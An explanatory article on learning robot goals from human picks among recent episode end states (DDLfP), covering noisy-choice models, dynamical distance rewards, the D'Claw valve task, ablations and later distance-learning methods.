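# Eliciting Goal States from Human Preference Queries in Reinforcement Learning

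## What is the problem of telling a learning machine its goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total future reward. People must decide which outcomes to reward and express that decision in a form that a computer can evaluate many thousands of times without help. This is easy for a board game with fixed rules but much harder for a robot handling real objects.

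One way around the difficulty is to show a person two or more options and ask which they prefer, which is called a preference query. In *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019) built a system in which the options are situations the robot has already reached. The person's choice becomes the goal, and the robot practises reaching it. Ten such choices were enough for a real robot hand to learn to turn a valve.

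### The valve task

The hand is the D'Claw, a low-cost research robot with three fingers and nine motorised joints. *ROBEL* (Ahn, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes the robot and a set of benchmark tasks, including rotating an object from 0 to 180 degrees. This task is simple enough to introduce the basic terms.

The state describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment: the joint angles, the joint speeds and the angle of the valve. An action is a set of nine joint positions for the motors to move to, and the hand receives a new one every tenth of a second. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In practice it is a neural network, usually one that outputs probabilities so that the hand tries varied movements. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. Hartikainen and colleagues use episodes of 200 steps, or about 20 seconds at that rate. Each step earns a reward,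 and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total, often with later rewards counting for slightly less.

The replay pool stores states and actions from past episodes. Many algorithms train on samples from this pool, so one movement of the fingers can be used in many updates. The pool doesn't need to contain rewards. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) computed rewards each time they sampled from the pool, which let them rescore old experience after their reward had changed. This is useful if the goal changes during training.

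A goal-conditioned policy takes both the state and the goal as inputs, so one network can turn a valve to 90 or 180 degrees on request. An ordinary policy takes only the state, and the reward specifies its goal. Hartikainen and colleagues use an ordinary policy and train it toward one goal at a time.

### Sparse and shaped rewards

The simplest reward for the valve is 0 when it is at 180 degrees and −1 at every other step. This reward is called sparse because it is the same everywhere except at the goal. It describes the task correctly, since the policy with the highest total reward reaches the goal fastest.

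Over a 200-step episode, a hand that never touches the valve gets a total reward of −200, and so does a hand that turns it 170 degrees and stops. A learning algorithm improves a policy by shifting it toward actions that led to higher totals. Here all the totals are equal until the hand first reaches the goal, so until then the reward gives the algorithm no direction in which to improve.

How long the first success takes depends on how many things have to go right in a row. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) uses a toy problem with a chain of n states and a reward at the far end. A random sequence of actions reaches the reward with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about one in a million for n = 20. In a similar example from *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), each action flips one bit in a row of n bits, and the reward is −1 until the row matches a target. Beyond 40 bits there are more than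 a trillion arrangements, and standard algorithms fail because they never receive any reward except −1.

These are worst cases. Random finger movements do at least nudge a valve, and an agent can sometimes learn before its first success. In *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024), an agent received no rewards, only one observation of the goal, a block lying in the left-hand bin. It learned to move the hand, then to push the block, then to pick it up, all before it had ever put the block in that bin. The paper offers hints about why this works but no clear theory. Even when the reward signal provides no information, the agent's experience still contains information about which states lead to which, and some methods can use it.

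Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) find in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that most robotic learning systems still rely on a success signal at the end of the task, which gives little indication of whether a particular movement helped, did nothing or undid earlier work.

The usual remedy is a shaped reward, one that rises as the robot gets closer. For the valve, Ahn and colleagues add up five terms, with angles in radians:

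- minus 5 times the angle still to turn
- minus the distance of the fingers from a nominal pose
- minus the speed of the joints
- plus 10 if the remaining angle is below 0.25 (about 14 degrees)
- plus 50 if it is below 0.1 (about 6 degrees)

The first term is −15.7 at the start and −7.9 after a quarter turn, so partial progress raises the reward immediately. But somebody had to choose every term and weight, and those choices affect learning. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) compared three hand-written rewards for the same valve in simulation and found that a penalty on speed slowed learning because it reduced exploration.

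A plausible reward formula can also be wrong. Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, describes a robot that had to drape a cloth over a box, with a reward based on the gripper's straight-line distance to its final position. The gripper moved in a straight line, which cannot drape the cloth. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note more generally that shaping a reward often makes it more likely to favour behaviour that merely tends to accompany success.

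Writing a reward is harder when the machine has only camera images, because all the valve formulas above contain the valve's angle. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, none of which is the angle. Subtracting the current image from a picture of the goal does not help much, because fingers and shadows can change more pixels than the valve does. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), the D'Claw learned to turn a valve from camera images, but the reward depended on the valve's true angle, measured by a motor attached to it. Singh and colleagues object that this defeats much of the purpose of learning from images, because the engineer must either build the perception system that such learning was meant to avoid or add sensors for every new task, such as thermal cameras for a robot that pours liquids.

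### Ways to convey a task

A person who cannot write a good formula has other options. They differ in what they ask of the person. (A label, below, is one human answer of any kind.)

- A programmed reward demands an engineer, plus sensors for whatever the formula mentions. Once it exists, it costs the user nothing per use.
- Demonstrations demand someone who can do the task with the robot's body, by moving its joints by hand or by remote control. Zhu and colleagues recorded 20 for the valve and cut training from 7.4 hours to 3.0, though the programmed reward stayed in place and the demonstrations only sped things up. Other methods infer the reward from demonstrations alone. As Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, point out, this does not suit a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the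 learner struggles to outperform its demonstrator.
- Pictures of success demand that someone arrange the scene as it should end up and photograph it, perhaps dozens of times. The system then trains a classifier to tell success from failure, and the classifier's output serves as the reward. Singh shows how this can go wrong: a robot arm moved into a peculiar position unlike anything in the training pictures, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 with the task undone.
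- Success-or-failure labels demand only a yes or a no about one outcome. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls them perhaps the simplest option. A training run produces tens or hundreds of thousands of states, however, so a person can label only a sliver of them, and early on nearly every honest answer is no.
- Comparisons of short behaviour clips demand a relative judgement. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of one to two seconds each, and the average answer took three to five seconds. They found comparisons easier for people than numerical scores in some domains. Singh and colleagues are less sure, since at the start of training all the clips may be equally bad. In long tasks, according to *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, a single overall preference becomes hard to give and ambiguous to interpret.
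- A pick from a slate demands one choice from a small set of outcomes. The slate is the set shown in one query, and the pick is the single state the user chooses. Nothing in the slate has to be a success, since the user can pick whatever comes closest.

Hartikainen and colleagues argue that a pick is much less work than a set of goal pictures. A pick takes only a button press, possibly from another building, while a picture requires physically arranging the scene. This seems right for a valve, although they based their argument on the kind of work involved and did not time anyone doing it.

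The list omits plain language, but Zhang and colleagues report that most models that score a robot's progress now take the goal in words. A goal in words takes little effort to write and fits existing language models, but it can leave physical details open. For example, "Turn the valve halfway" does not specify the position from which to measure halfway.

### A whole reward function or only a goal state

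The options above also differ in how much they convey. A reward function gives a number for every state the robot might enter. Christiano and colleagues use clip comparisons to fit such a function, so that its totals over the clips explain people's answers. A pick instead supplies a goal state, which is one particular situation of the robot and its surroundings that the system trains to reach.

Specifying a goal state takes much less information than ranking every state. Suppose only the valve's angle matters, in steps of 10 degrees. There are then 36 possible goals, but 36 factorial, or roughly 4 × 10⁴¹, ways to rank the positions from best to worst. These counts somewhat overstate the difference, because nobody collects full rankings and a neural network can generalise from a few comparisons.

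The bigger saving is probably that the user doesn't have to supply the value of every state other than the goal. Once there is a goal, a state's value depends largely on how long it takes to reach the goal from there. That time depends on the hand and the valve, so the robot can measure it by practising.

Asking only for a goal state is a smaller request, but it also conveys less about what the person wants. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, and no single state can describe that movement. A final state also does not show how fast or smoothly a robot moved, or what it damaged along the way. A goal state can also be too narrow. Singh's robot had to put a book into any free slot on a shelf, but a single goal state would have specified only one slot.

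### A model of noisy choice

People do not always choose the option they value most. They misjudge distances, press the wrong button or lose interest. Any method that learns from choices therefore needs some assumption about how answers relate to values, and the standard one, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set it out, makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of its value:

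P(pick i) = exp(β·vᵢ) / [exp(β·v₁) + exp(β·v₂) + … + exp(β·vₙ)]

Here vᵢ is the value of option i to the user, and β is a reliability parameter. When β = 0, the user picks at random, and as β grows, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. Jeon and colleagues also apply the formula beyond explicit queries. For example, they treat a demonstration as a choice from all the movements the person could have shown.

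Suppose a slate has three valve positions with 30, 60 and 120 degrees still to turn. If the value of a position is minus the remaining angle divided by 30, the values are −1, −2 and −4. For β = 1 the exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, which add up to 0.522, so the user's chance of picking the best position is 0.368 / 0.522, or about 71%.

| Angle still to turn | Value | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
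|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | −1 | 33.3% | 70.5% | 95.2% |
| 60° | −2 | 33.3% | 25.9% | 4.7% |
| 120° | −4 | 33.3% | 3.5% | 0.01% |

With two options the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(v₁ − v₂)))

Between the 30-degree and 60-degree positions, β = 1 gives a probability of 73%. Only the difference between the two values matters, so adding 100 to both doesn't change this probability. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

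A learning system inverts the model to find the values that would have made the observed answers likely. If it assumes a perfectly reliable user, with β infinite, each answer becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option is at least as good as every other option shown. A method that takes each answer at face value makes this assumption, even if it isn't stated.

The exponential is less arbitrary than it looks. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) explains why, using an argument whose core comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. The argument assumes that the odds between two options are a function ψ(d) of the difference d in their values, and don't depend on which other options are available. With three options A, B and C, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C, so ψ(d₁)·ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with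 this property are exponentials. With only two options, this condition doesn't apply, and other curves would do as well.

Real answers depart from the model in at least two ways, one of which is carelessness. When a person compares the 30-degree position with the 120-degree one, the model with β = 3 predicts a wrong answer about once in 8,000 queries, but no human is that accurate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which raises the predicted error rate to about 5%.

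The other concerns similar options. The derivation requires that the odds between two options not depend on the rest of the slate, and Pitis notes that this fails when options are similar. If the slate above gains a second, practically identical 30-degree position, the model at β = 1 gives the two copies 83% between them, up from 71% for the original alone, and the 60-degree position drops from 26% to 15%. A user who regards the copies as one outcome would have no reason to change their mind about the 60-degree position. Slates of recent episodes are prone to this because a policy that changes little between episodes keeps producing nearly identical results.

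## How does one pick from a slate become a goal?

In Hartikainen and colleagues' method, dynamical distance learning from preferences (DDLfP), whatever state the user picks becomes the goal until the next pick. The method does not model how reliable the user is. The dynamical distance from one state to another is the average number of time steps a policy takes to get there, given that it does.

### The query loop

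Training repeats four steps:

1. The robot runs one episode, and the program adds the states and actions to the replay pool.
2. A neural network learns to estimate dynamical distances from recent episodes.
3. The program sets the goal.
4. The policy trains to reduce the estimated distance to the goal.

The user takes part only in step 3, and only occasionally, because the program keeps using the latest pick between queries. On the robot hand, the query interval (the amount of practice between rounds of questions) was 10,000 steps, which is 50 episodes or about 17 minutes of movement. The ten queries fell in the first four hours of an eight-hour run, and the hand practised without further guidance for the other four.

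At each query, the program shows pictures of how the latest episodes ended, and the user picks the one closest to what they want. Someone who wants a legged robot to walk forward might pick the picture where it got furthest in that direction. From then on, step 4 uses the distance to the picked state.

Each new goal also requires recomputing the rewards in the replay pool. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025), a later system, advances its goal in a similar way, but an AI model compares images in place of the user. It updates the goal and recomputes all the stored rewards every 5,000 steps.

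### What the slate contains

In simulation, the slate holds the final states of the last five episodes. On the robot, it holds the final states of the last ten, plus the current goal. Hartikainen and colleagues showed these eleven options as a row of images, with the current goal at the right-hand end, and the user typed a number from 0 to 10.

The eleventh option matters because the latest episodes can all be worse than the current goal. The hand may have reached a good position once, by luck, and not yet learned to get back. If the user had to choose among the ten new states, the goal would then move backwards. With the current goal on the slate, a user who always picks the best option gets

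v(new goal) = max(v(current goal), v₁, v₂, …, v₁₀)

where v is a state's value to the user and v₁ to v₁₀ are the values of the ten new states. The goal can stay where it is or improve, but it can't get worse. The option is also useful late in training, when the goal is right and the user wants to leave it alone.

If the user picks the wrong goal, the better one leaves the slate, and the user can get it back only if one of the next episodes shown happens to end at that goal. Zakharov and Whiteson keep up to ten candidate goals and compare them repeatedly, so one wrong answer does less damage.

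In simulation, the slates apparently lacked the extra option, since Hartikainen and colleagues treat each query as a choice of one state out of five. If so, the goal could get worse whenever five episodes in a row ended badly.

Either way, the user sees only ten of the 10,000 states the hand passes through between two queries. The user sees nothing from the first 40 of the 50 episodes, although they still train the policy and the distance network. The slate also leaves out the middle of every episode, so if the hand turns the valve to the perfect angle and then knocks it away, the user can't pick that state. *GoalLadder* avoids this by drawing its candidates at random from the whole of the latest episode. Leaving out the middle probably matters little for a policy that has learned to reach its goal and stay there.

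### Why candidates are states the robot has already reached

The robot trains toward a state from the replay pool, one it has already reached, because the distance network's estimates for such states are based on data. The network learns from pairs of states from the same episode, together with the number of steps between them. If the valve has never turned past 60 degrees, the network has never been trained on an image of it at 180, and its estimate of the distance to that image could be almost anything. A policy trained on such estimates would be following the network's errors.

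This also favours recent states over old ones, because the network trains only on recent experience. For the robot hand, that is the last 100,000 steps, or 500 episodes of 200 steps each. For a simulated four-legged robot, it is the last 10,000 steps, or ten full-length episodes. A state that the four-legged robot last visited 50 episodes ago may therefore be nearly as unfamiliar to the network as one the robot has never visited.

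A single lucky episode can put a state on the slate, and the policy then has to learn to reach that state on demand.

### How the goal moves forward

If the robot only returned to its goal, every slate would look much the same and the goal would not change. Hartikainen and colleagues therefore let the policy act for the first 90% of each episode and use random actions for the rest. The hand tries to reach the goal for 18 seconds, then moves its fingers randomly for two seconds (20 steps). Simulated episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the last 100 are random.

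The slate shows the final state of each episode, where the random movement ended up. Most of these states will be no better than the goal, but the user needs only one better state. If each episode has a 10% chance of ending in a state better than the goal, a slate of ten contains at least one improvement 65% of the time, and a slate of five 41% of the time. The random actions also make the options more varied, so the user's choice is more meaningful.

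The toy chain in *Prioritized Experience Replay* shows how much it helps to return to a good state before exploring. Random actions get through a chain of 20 states about once in a million episodes. Suppose the user instead moves the goal forward five states at a time, and the policy learns to return reliably to each new goal. Random actions then reach the next goal about once in 32 episodes. A slate of ten has a 27% chance of including such an episode, so each advance takes about four queries on average, and the whole chain takes about 15. At 50 episodes per query, that is a little over 700 episodes instead of a million. The estimate ignores smaller advances, which a real user would also pick, but it depends heavily on the policy learning to return.

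It also depends on random actions being able to improve on the goal. Two seconds of random finger movement can plausibly nudge a valve further, but it is much less likely to pick up a block, which takes a sequence of well-timed movements. The policy's own variability helps somewhat.

Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) object in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* that this kind of exploration is limited to the exact state the person selected. Between queries, the robot keeps returning to that state even if it has since found a better one. This matters most when the query interval is long, and in their tests of the method, some runs failed altogether when queries were rare. They instead train a goal selector, a model that learns from human comparisons to score any state by its closeness to the goal, so the robot can move on to better states without waiting for the next answer.

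They also time the random actions differently, starting them as soon as the robot reaches its target or stops making progress. Under the fixed 90% rule, a hand that reaches its goal in five seconds stays there for another 13 seconds before it tries anything new, while a slow one starts moving at random before it has arrived. But the fixed rule doesn't require the program to detect arrival, which is easy with coordinates but harder with camera images. For images, Torne and colleagues had to train an extra network to judge whether two of them were only a few steps apart.

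### An invented example

The run below is a made-up example. The user wants the valve at 180 degrees, and the first goal is the starting position. Each slate uses the robot layout, which is ten final states plus the current goal.

| Query | Final valve angles, in degrees (options 0 to 9) | Current goal (option 10) | User types | New goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 5, −10, 15, 0, 30, 5, −5, 10, 0 | 0° | 5 | 30° |
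| 2 | 25, 35, 30, 10, 40, 30, 55, 20, 35, 30 | 30° | 6 | 55° |
| 3 | 40, 45, 30, 20, 45, 35, 40, 10, 45, 35 | 55° | 10 | 55° |
| 4 | 55, 70, 60, 95, 50, 65, 55, 80, 60, 45 | 55° | 3 | 95° |
| 5 | 90, 100, 95, 120, 85, 135, 95, 110, 100, 90 | 95° | 5 | 135° |

At the first query, the policy has learned almost nothing, and one episode has turned the valve 30 degrees by accident. By the second query, the policy has learned to reach that position, and six of the ten episodes end within 5 degrees of it. In one episode, random movement has turned the valve further, to 55 degrees.

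The policy has not yet mastered the 55-degree goal by the third query. Every new state falls short, so the user types 10 to keep the goal where it is. Without that option, the best pick would have moved the goal back to 45 degrees. After another 50 episodes of practice, the hand reaches 55 degrees and sometimes goes well past it.

After five queries the goal is at 135 degrees, still short of the 180 degrees the user wants. The user has never shown the robot a valve at that angle or told it the target.

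The real run had ten queries. Hartikainen and colleagues published its slates as rows of camera images, with the user's picks outlined in white. The user had to judge the angles by eye, which is harder than it looks in the table. To go from 0 to 180 degrees in ten picks, the goal had to advance an average of 18 degrees per pick, compared with 27 in the invented run, so it could move more slowly or sometimes stay in place.

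Some tasks don't need the goal to advance. In a simulated pole-balancing task, the pole starts in the position where it should stay, so a single query was enough. Running, by contrast, has no final position, so the user can keep picking whichever state is furthest along.

### Other ways to choose the goal

Hartikainen and colleagues also mention two ways for a user to set the goal more directly. One is to specify the full goal state, which for a robot that works from camera images means supplying an image of the finished task.

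Stating the goal removes the need for intermediate picks, but the distance network may have no data near the goal. A fixed goal works well in the small simulated maze that Hartikainen and colleagues use as a demonstration, because every episode starts at a random point and the training data cover the whole maze. If a hand has never turned the valve more than 30 degrees, the network has no data near a goal of 180 degrees.

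The user can also select a state by hand from the replay pool. The goal is still a state the robot has reached, and the user can choose from everything the slate leaves out, including the middle of each episode. But the pool grows by 10,000 states between queries, and the user has to look through them. The slate leaves out most of these states so that the user can answer quickly.

A program can search many more candidates than a person can. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a pool of 512 recently visited states. Every 25 steps, it draws 32 of them at random and heads for the one that a learned score ranks highest relative to the final goal. This agent needs the final goal from the start, whereas in DDLfP the goal may exist only in the user's head.

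Hartikainen and colleagues have a version that needs no final goal either. It chooses the recent state with the greatest estimated distance from the start. With this method, simulated robots learned to run without human input, but in various directions. When a simulated user (a program that answers queries from a known task score) made the picks, the robots ran in the direction that the score rewarded.

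## How does a goal state become a reward?

The human's choice gives a single goal state, such as the valve at 55 degrees, but training the policy requires a reward at every step. DDLfP uses the negative of the dynamical distance, which is the expected number of steps left to reach the goal. If the hand is about 40 steps from the goal, the reward is −40, and a movement that brings it to 35 steps away raises the reward to −35.

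### The definition of dynamical distance

Hartikainen and colleagues write the distance from a state s to a state s′ under a policy π as

d^π(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γ^(t−i) · c(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) | sᵢ = s, sⱼ = s′, j ≥ i ], with t running from i to j − 1

E is an average over episodes in which the policy passes through s at step i and s′ at a later step j. The cost of one step is c, and γ discounts later costs. Hartikainen and colleagues set both to 1, so the distance is the average number of steps, j − i. A different c could assign a higher cost to forceful movements.

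The distance depends on the policy, since a clumsy hand takes longer than a skilled one to make the same turn. It also depends on direction, because dropping a block takes less time than picking it up.

This distance can also break the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance through a third. Suppose a policy takes 10 steps from A to C on nine trips out of ten, and on the tenth takes one step to B and one more to C. The distance from A to C is the average, 9.2 steps, although the distances from A to B and from B to C add up to only 2.

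### Learning by counting steps

To train the distance network, the program chooses a random moment i in a recorded episode and a random later moment j. The network receives the two states and predicts the number of steps between them. Training minimises the squared error:

L(ψ) = ½ · E[ (d_ψ(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (j − i))² ]

where ψ stands for the network's weights. Suppose the valve goes from 20 to 50 degrees in 12 steps in one episode and in 20 steps in another. A prediction of 16 is off by 4 both times, for a loss of 8. A prediction of 12 is right once and off by 8 once, for a loss of 16. The loss is lowest at the average, 16, which is the dynamical distance.

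This step uses no human labels. The step counts come from the order of the recording, and a 200-step episode provides one for each of its 20,100 pairs of different moments. On the robot hand, the user makes one pick every 50 episodes, and those episodes contain about a million pairs.

Episodes of limited length distort the estimates. From step 150 of a 200-step episode, the program can record trips of at most 50 steps. If a trip usually takes 80 steps, only unusually quick ones appear in this data, so the estimate is too low. Hartikainen and colleagues did not find this a major limitation, since the error shrinks for shorter distances.

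"Eliciting Goal States from Human Preference Queries in Reinforcement Learning" checks its method in an S-shaped maze, where the learned distances follow the corridors. A point just across a wall from the goal is close in a straight line but many steps away. A reward based on the number of steps leads the robot around the wall, while one based on straight-line distance would lead it into the wall.

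### Why the policy should not simply follow the distance

The most direct way to use the distance is to always choose the action that leads to the state with the lowest distance to the goal. This greedy approach can fail badly because the distance is an average over only the attempts that reached the goal. A failed attempt contributes no pair of states ending at the goal, so it doesn't change the average.

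Hartikainen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two routes. The risky route has one intermediate state, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise falls into a trap it can't leave. The safe route has two intermediate states and always reaches the goal. The risky route takes two steps whenever it succeeds, so its distance is 2 regardless of p. The safe route's distance is 3, so a greedy agent takes the risky route even if p is 0.01.

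DDLfP instead treats the distance as a penalty at every step and trains the policy to minimise the total:

L(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · d^π(sₜ, g) ]

where g is the goal. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm estimates this total from failed episodes as well as successful ones, so time in the trap now counts.

Suppose the network assigns the trap a distance of 10, and an agent that falls in stays there for ten steps. Ignoring discounting and the starting state, which both routes share, the total penalty is 2 + 1 = 3 for the safe route and 1 + 100·(1 − p) on average for the risky route.

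| Chance that the risky route works | Greedy choice | Total, risky route | Total, safe route | Choice by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | risky | 2 | 3 | risky |
| 90% | risky | 11 | 3 | safe |
| 50% | risky | 51 | 3 | safe |

This correction works only if the network assigns the trap a large distance, and nothing in the training data guarantees that. No episode leads from the trap to the goal, so the distance from the trap is undefined and the network has to extrapolate. If the network assigned it 0.1, the risky route would have the lower total for every value of p.

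Hartikainen and colleagues support the correction with a derivation in which every step before the goal carries a penalty of 1. Adding up the steps remaining at each point in a k-step trip gives k + (k − 1) + … + 1, or k(k + 1)/2. The total is 55 for ten steps and 210 for twenty, which strongly discourages actions that might lead to a long delay. But the derivation assumes that the agent always reaches the goal fairly quickly, and it gives terminal states no penalty, so it covers slow trips better than failures that end the episode.

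The more recent *ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) shows how much the greedy approach leaves out. It compares two actions that both take 200 steps when they succeed, but one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. Step-count regression gives both the same distance. Within a window of 1,000 steps, however, the expected discounted waiting time is 226 steps for the reliable action and 587 for the unreliable one. When Bohlinger and Peters trained a simulated robot to follow the learned distance alone, it did not learn at all.

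### Convergence to shortest paths

Minimising a sum of distances is not obviously the same as arriving quickly. Hartikainen and colleagues prove that it leads to the same result when the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same effect. Let π be the old policy and π′ the policy that minimises the sum of the old policy's distances. For any state s and goal g:

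- d^π′(s, g) ≤ d^π(s, g), so the new policy is never slower than the old one.
- If the two distances are equal, both equal the smallest possible distance, d*(s, g).

Repeating the procedure therefore shortens the paths until they can't get any shorter.

To prove that the new policy is never slower, suppose it were slower from some states. Among these, take the one closest to the goal under the old policy, K steps away. The new path from there has more steps than the old path, but its total can't be higher, because the new policy minimises that total. So at some step the new path must reach a state with a lower old distance than the old path has at that step. The new policy is slower from this state too, but the state is fewer than K steps from the goal under the old policy, which contradicts the choice of the closest such state.

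The proof that the process stops only at shortest paths is similar. If the old policy takes a needlessly long path from some states, consider the one with the shortest possible path to the goal. From that state, the first action on a shortest path leads to a state where the old policy already takes a shortest path. Switching to that action lowers the total, so a policy that minimises the total would differ from the old one.

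The theorem assumes exact distances and a policy trained to convergence before each distance update. The algorithm instead alternates small updates to the distances and the policy, though Hartikainen and colleagues think the result probably extends to that case. The theorem also assumes determinism, which doesn't hold for a real hand because its fingers can slip.

The theorem doesn't explain why greedy minimisation performed worse in simulation. The simulated tasks are deterministic, so the same route can't succeed on one attempt and fail on the next by chance. Hartikainen and colleagues write that they "do not fully understand why" greedy minimisation did worse. Part of the reason may be that the policy is random, so the same starting state can lead to success or failure even when the physics is fixed, and the distance still averages only over the successes. Network error may also contribute,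 since the distances of neighbouring states differ by about one step and a small error can reverse their order.

### The valve ablations

Hartikainen and colleagues tested these choices on the valve task in simulation by changing one part of the method at a time. They ran each version twice, once with low-dimensional measurements of the hand and valve and once with camera images.

| Version | From measurements | From images |
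|---|---|---|
| Regression on step counts, summed distance (DDLfP) | learns | learns |
| Regression on step counts, greedy use | fails | fails |
| Distance learned by temporal differences | fails | fails |
| Reward of −1 until the goal (hindsight experience replay) | learns | fails |

Temporal-difference learning trains a network partly on its own predictions. The target for a state is 1 plus the network's current estimate for the next state, so both information about the goal and errors in the estimates spread backwards one step at a time. If each estimate adds half a step of error in the same direction, the estimate for a state 100 steps from the goal is off by 50. Regression avoids this build-up because its target is the actual number of steps in the recording.

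Hindsight experience replay keeps the sparse reward but changes the goal after the episode. Suppose the hand aims for 180 degrees and ends at 40. The program also stores the episode as if 40 degrees had been the goal, so the last step counts as a success. A goal-conditioned policy can learn from that success and may generalise to other angles. Bohlinger and Peters trace the idea to 1993 work by Leslie Kaelbling, which used each observed movement to update estimates for several goals. In the valve comparison, Hartikainen and colleagues replaced the method's usual goal sampling with the picked states.

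Sparse rewards were good enough for the valve task when the goal was a short list of measurements. Only DDLfP learned the task from images. Hartikainen and colleagues point out that the original hindsight replay work used goals of 3 numbers, such as an object's position, whereas their image goals have 3,072. A person had to choose those 3 numbers.

Later evidence suggests that the number of state variables in the goal can greatly affect success. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) tested hindsight relabelling with five learning algorithms on simulated manipulation tasks. When the goal included every variable in the state, the average success rate was 24.5%. It rose to 55.0% when an extra input specified which variables counted, and to 60.6% when training used only the task's own variables. In a point maze, where the state contains little besides position,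 all three rates were between 47% and 48%.

Learning a distance does not by itself remove this difficulty. In one successful episode from the same study, the output of a distance network trained on full-state goals stayed near its maximum even as the cube reached its target, because the arm and gripper still did not match the goal. DDLfP's learning problem may have been easier because it trained toward one goal at a time and its recent episodes kept returning to that goal.

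An alternative is to learn which differences between images matter. In *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018) trained a network to guess, from the final image of an episode, which of several goals the agent had received. The network can guess correctly only from things the agent can control, so it learns to ignore the rest. The similarity it computes between the final image and the goal becomes the reward. The agent receives this reward only at the end of the episode, whereas dynamical distance provides one at every step.

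### The need for fresh experience

The distance depends on the policy, so training on old episodes can make the predicted distance wrong. Suppose an untrained hand takes 150 steps to turn the valve 90 degrees and a trained one takes 20. A network trained equally on both kinds of episode would predict the average, 85, which is wrong for both policies.

This is why DDLfP trains the distance network only on recent experience, which is roughly on-policy (collected by the current policy or one close to it). The policy can train on the whole replay pool because its learning algorithm is off-policy, so it can learn from actions that earlier policies chose. On the robot hand, this division kept the total experience close to the amount needed with a hand-tuned reward.

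But Hartikainen and colleagues name this restriction as one of their method's main limitations, because the network can't train in advance on recordings from earlier work, and one distance function can't easily serve many tasks.

Using imagined experience partly avoids this problem. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) describes LEXA, a system that also counts steps between states and uses minus the distance as the reward. Its episodes come from a world model, a network that predicts the results of the robot's actions. LEXA can therefore generate new episodes for the current policy without moving the robot, but any errors in the world model affect the distances.

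### Learning distances from old recordings

Other methods change what the network learns so that old recordings become useful. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, ask whether a distance represents the travel time of the policy that made the recordings or of the best possible policy. Step counts give the recording policy's travel time. Temporal-difference methods aim for the best policy's travel time but accumulate errors over long distances. In practice, methods that use the recording policy's distances often do better, so it is unclear whether these errors are a worse problem than measuring a policy that isn't the best.

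**Contrastive methods** train a network to distinguish states that came later in the same episode from states chosen at random. The resulting score reflects how likely the policy is to reach a state soon. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, turn this into a distance that allows for chance:

d(s, g) = min over policies of log[ P(g | start at g) / P(g | start at s) ]

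P is the probability of being at g at a random future moment, chosen so that earlier moments are more likely. This distance obeys the triangle inequality even when outcomes are random.

It also handles the risky route correctly. If the agent can stay at the goal, the numerator is 1, and a k-step route that works with probability p gives P = p·γᵏ. Dividing the distance by −log γ converts it to steps, which gives k + log p / log γ. With γ = 0.9 and p = 50%, the risky route is 8.6 steps long, compared with 3 for the safe one. The risky route is shorter only if it works more than 90% of the time.

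**Quasimetric methods** use a network whose distances always satisfy the triangle inequality but can differ by direction. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025) describes one such method, which trains the network to place consecutive states in a recording one step apart and all other pairs as far apart as the triangle inequality allows. If one recording goes from A to B in 30 steps and another goes from B to C in 20, the distance from A to C can be at most 50 steps, even if no recording connects them. Combining recordings like this is called stitching, and it makes episodes from outdated policies useful.

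However, this rule brings back the risky-route problem. A single lucky jump from the risky state to the goal would put the two one step apart, no matter how often other attempts failed. According to *GTRL* (2026), work on learning to reach goals from fixed recordings has traditionally assumed deterministic dynamics, where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

The 2025 method from Myers and colleagues, temporal metric distillation, combines the two approaches. It starts from a contrastive estimate, imposes the triangle inequality and adds a condition that averages over the possible results of each action. They prove that this converges to the best possible distances, even with random dynamics, if the recordings cover every state and action. These are some of their success rates on simulated benchmark tasks:

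| Task | Contrastive | Quasimetric | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, medium maze, needs stitching | 36.2% | 18.0% | 68.5% |
| Four-legged robot, maze with random teleports | 19.5% | 2.3% | 49.6% |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, camera images | 47.2% | 0.1% | 40.1% |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, needs stitching | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.7% |

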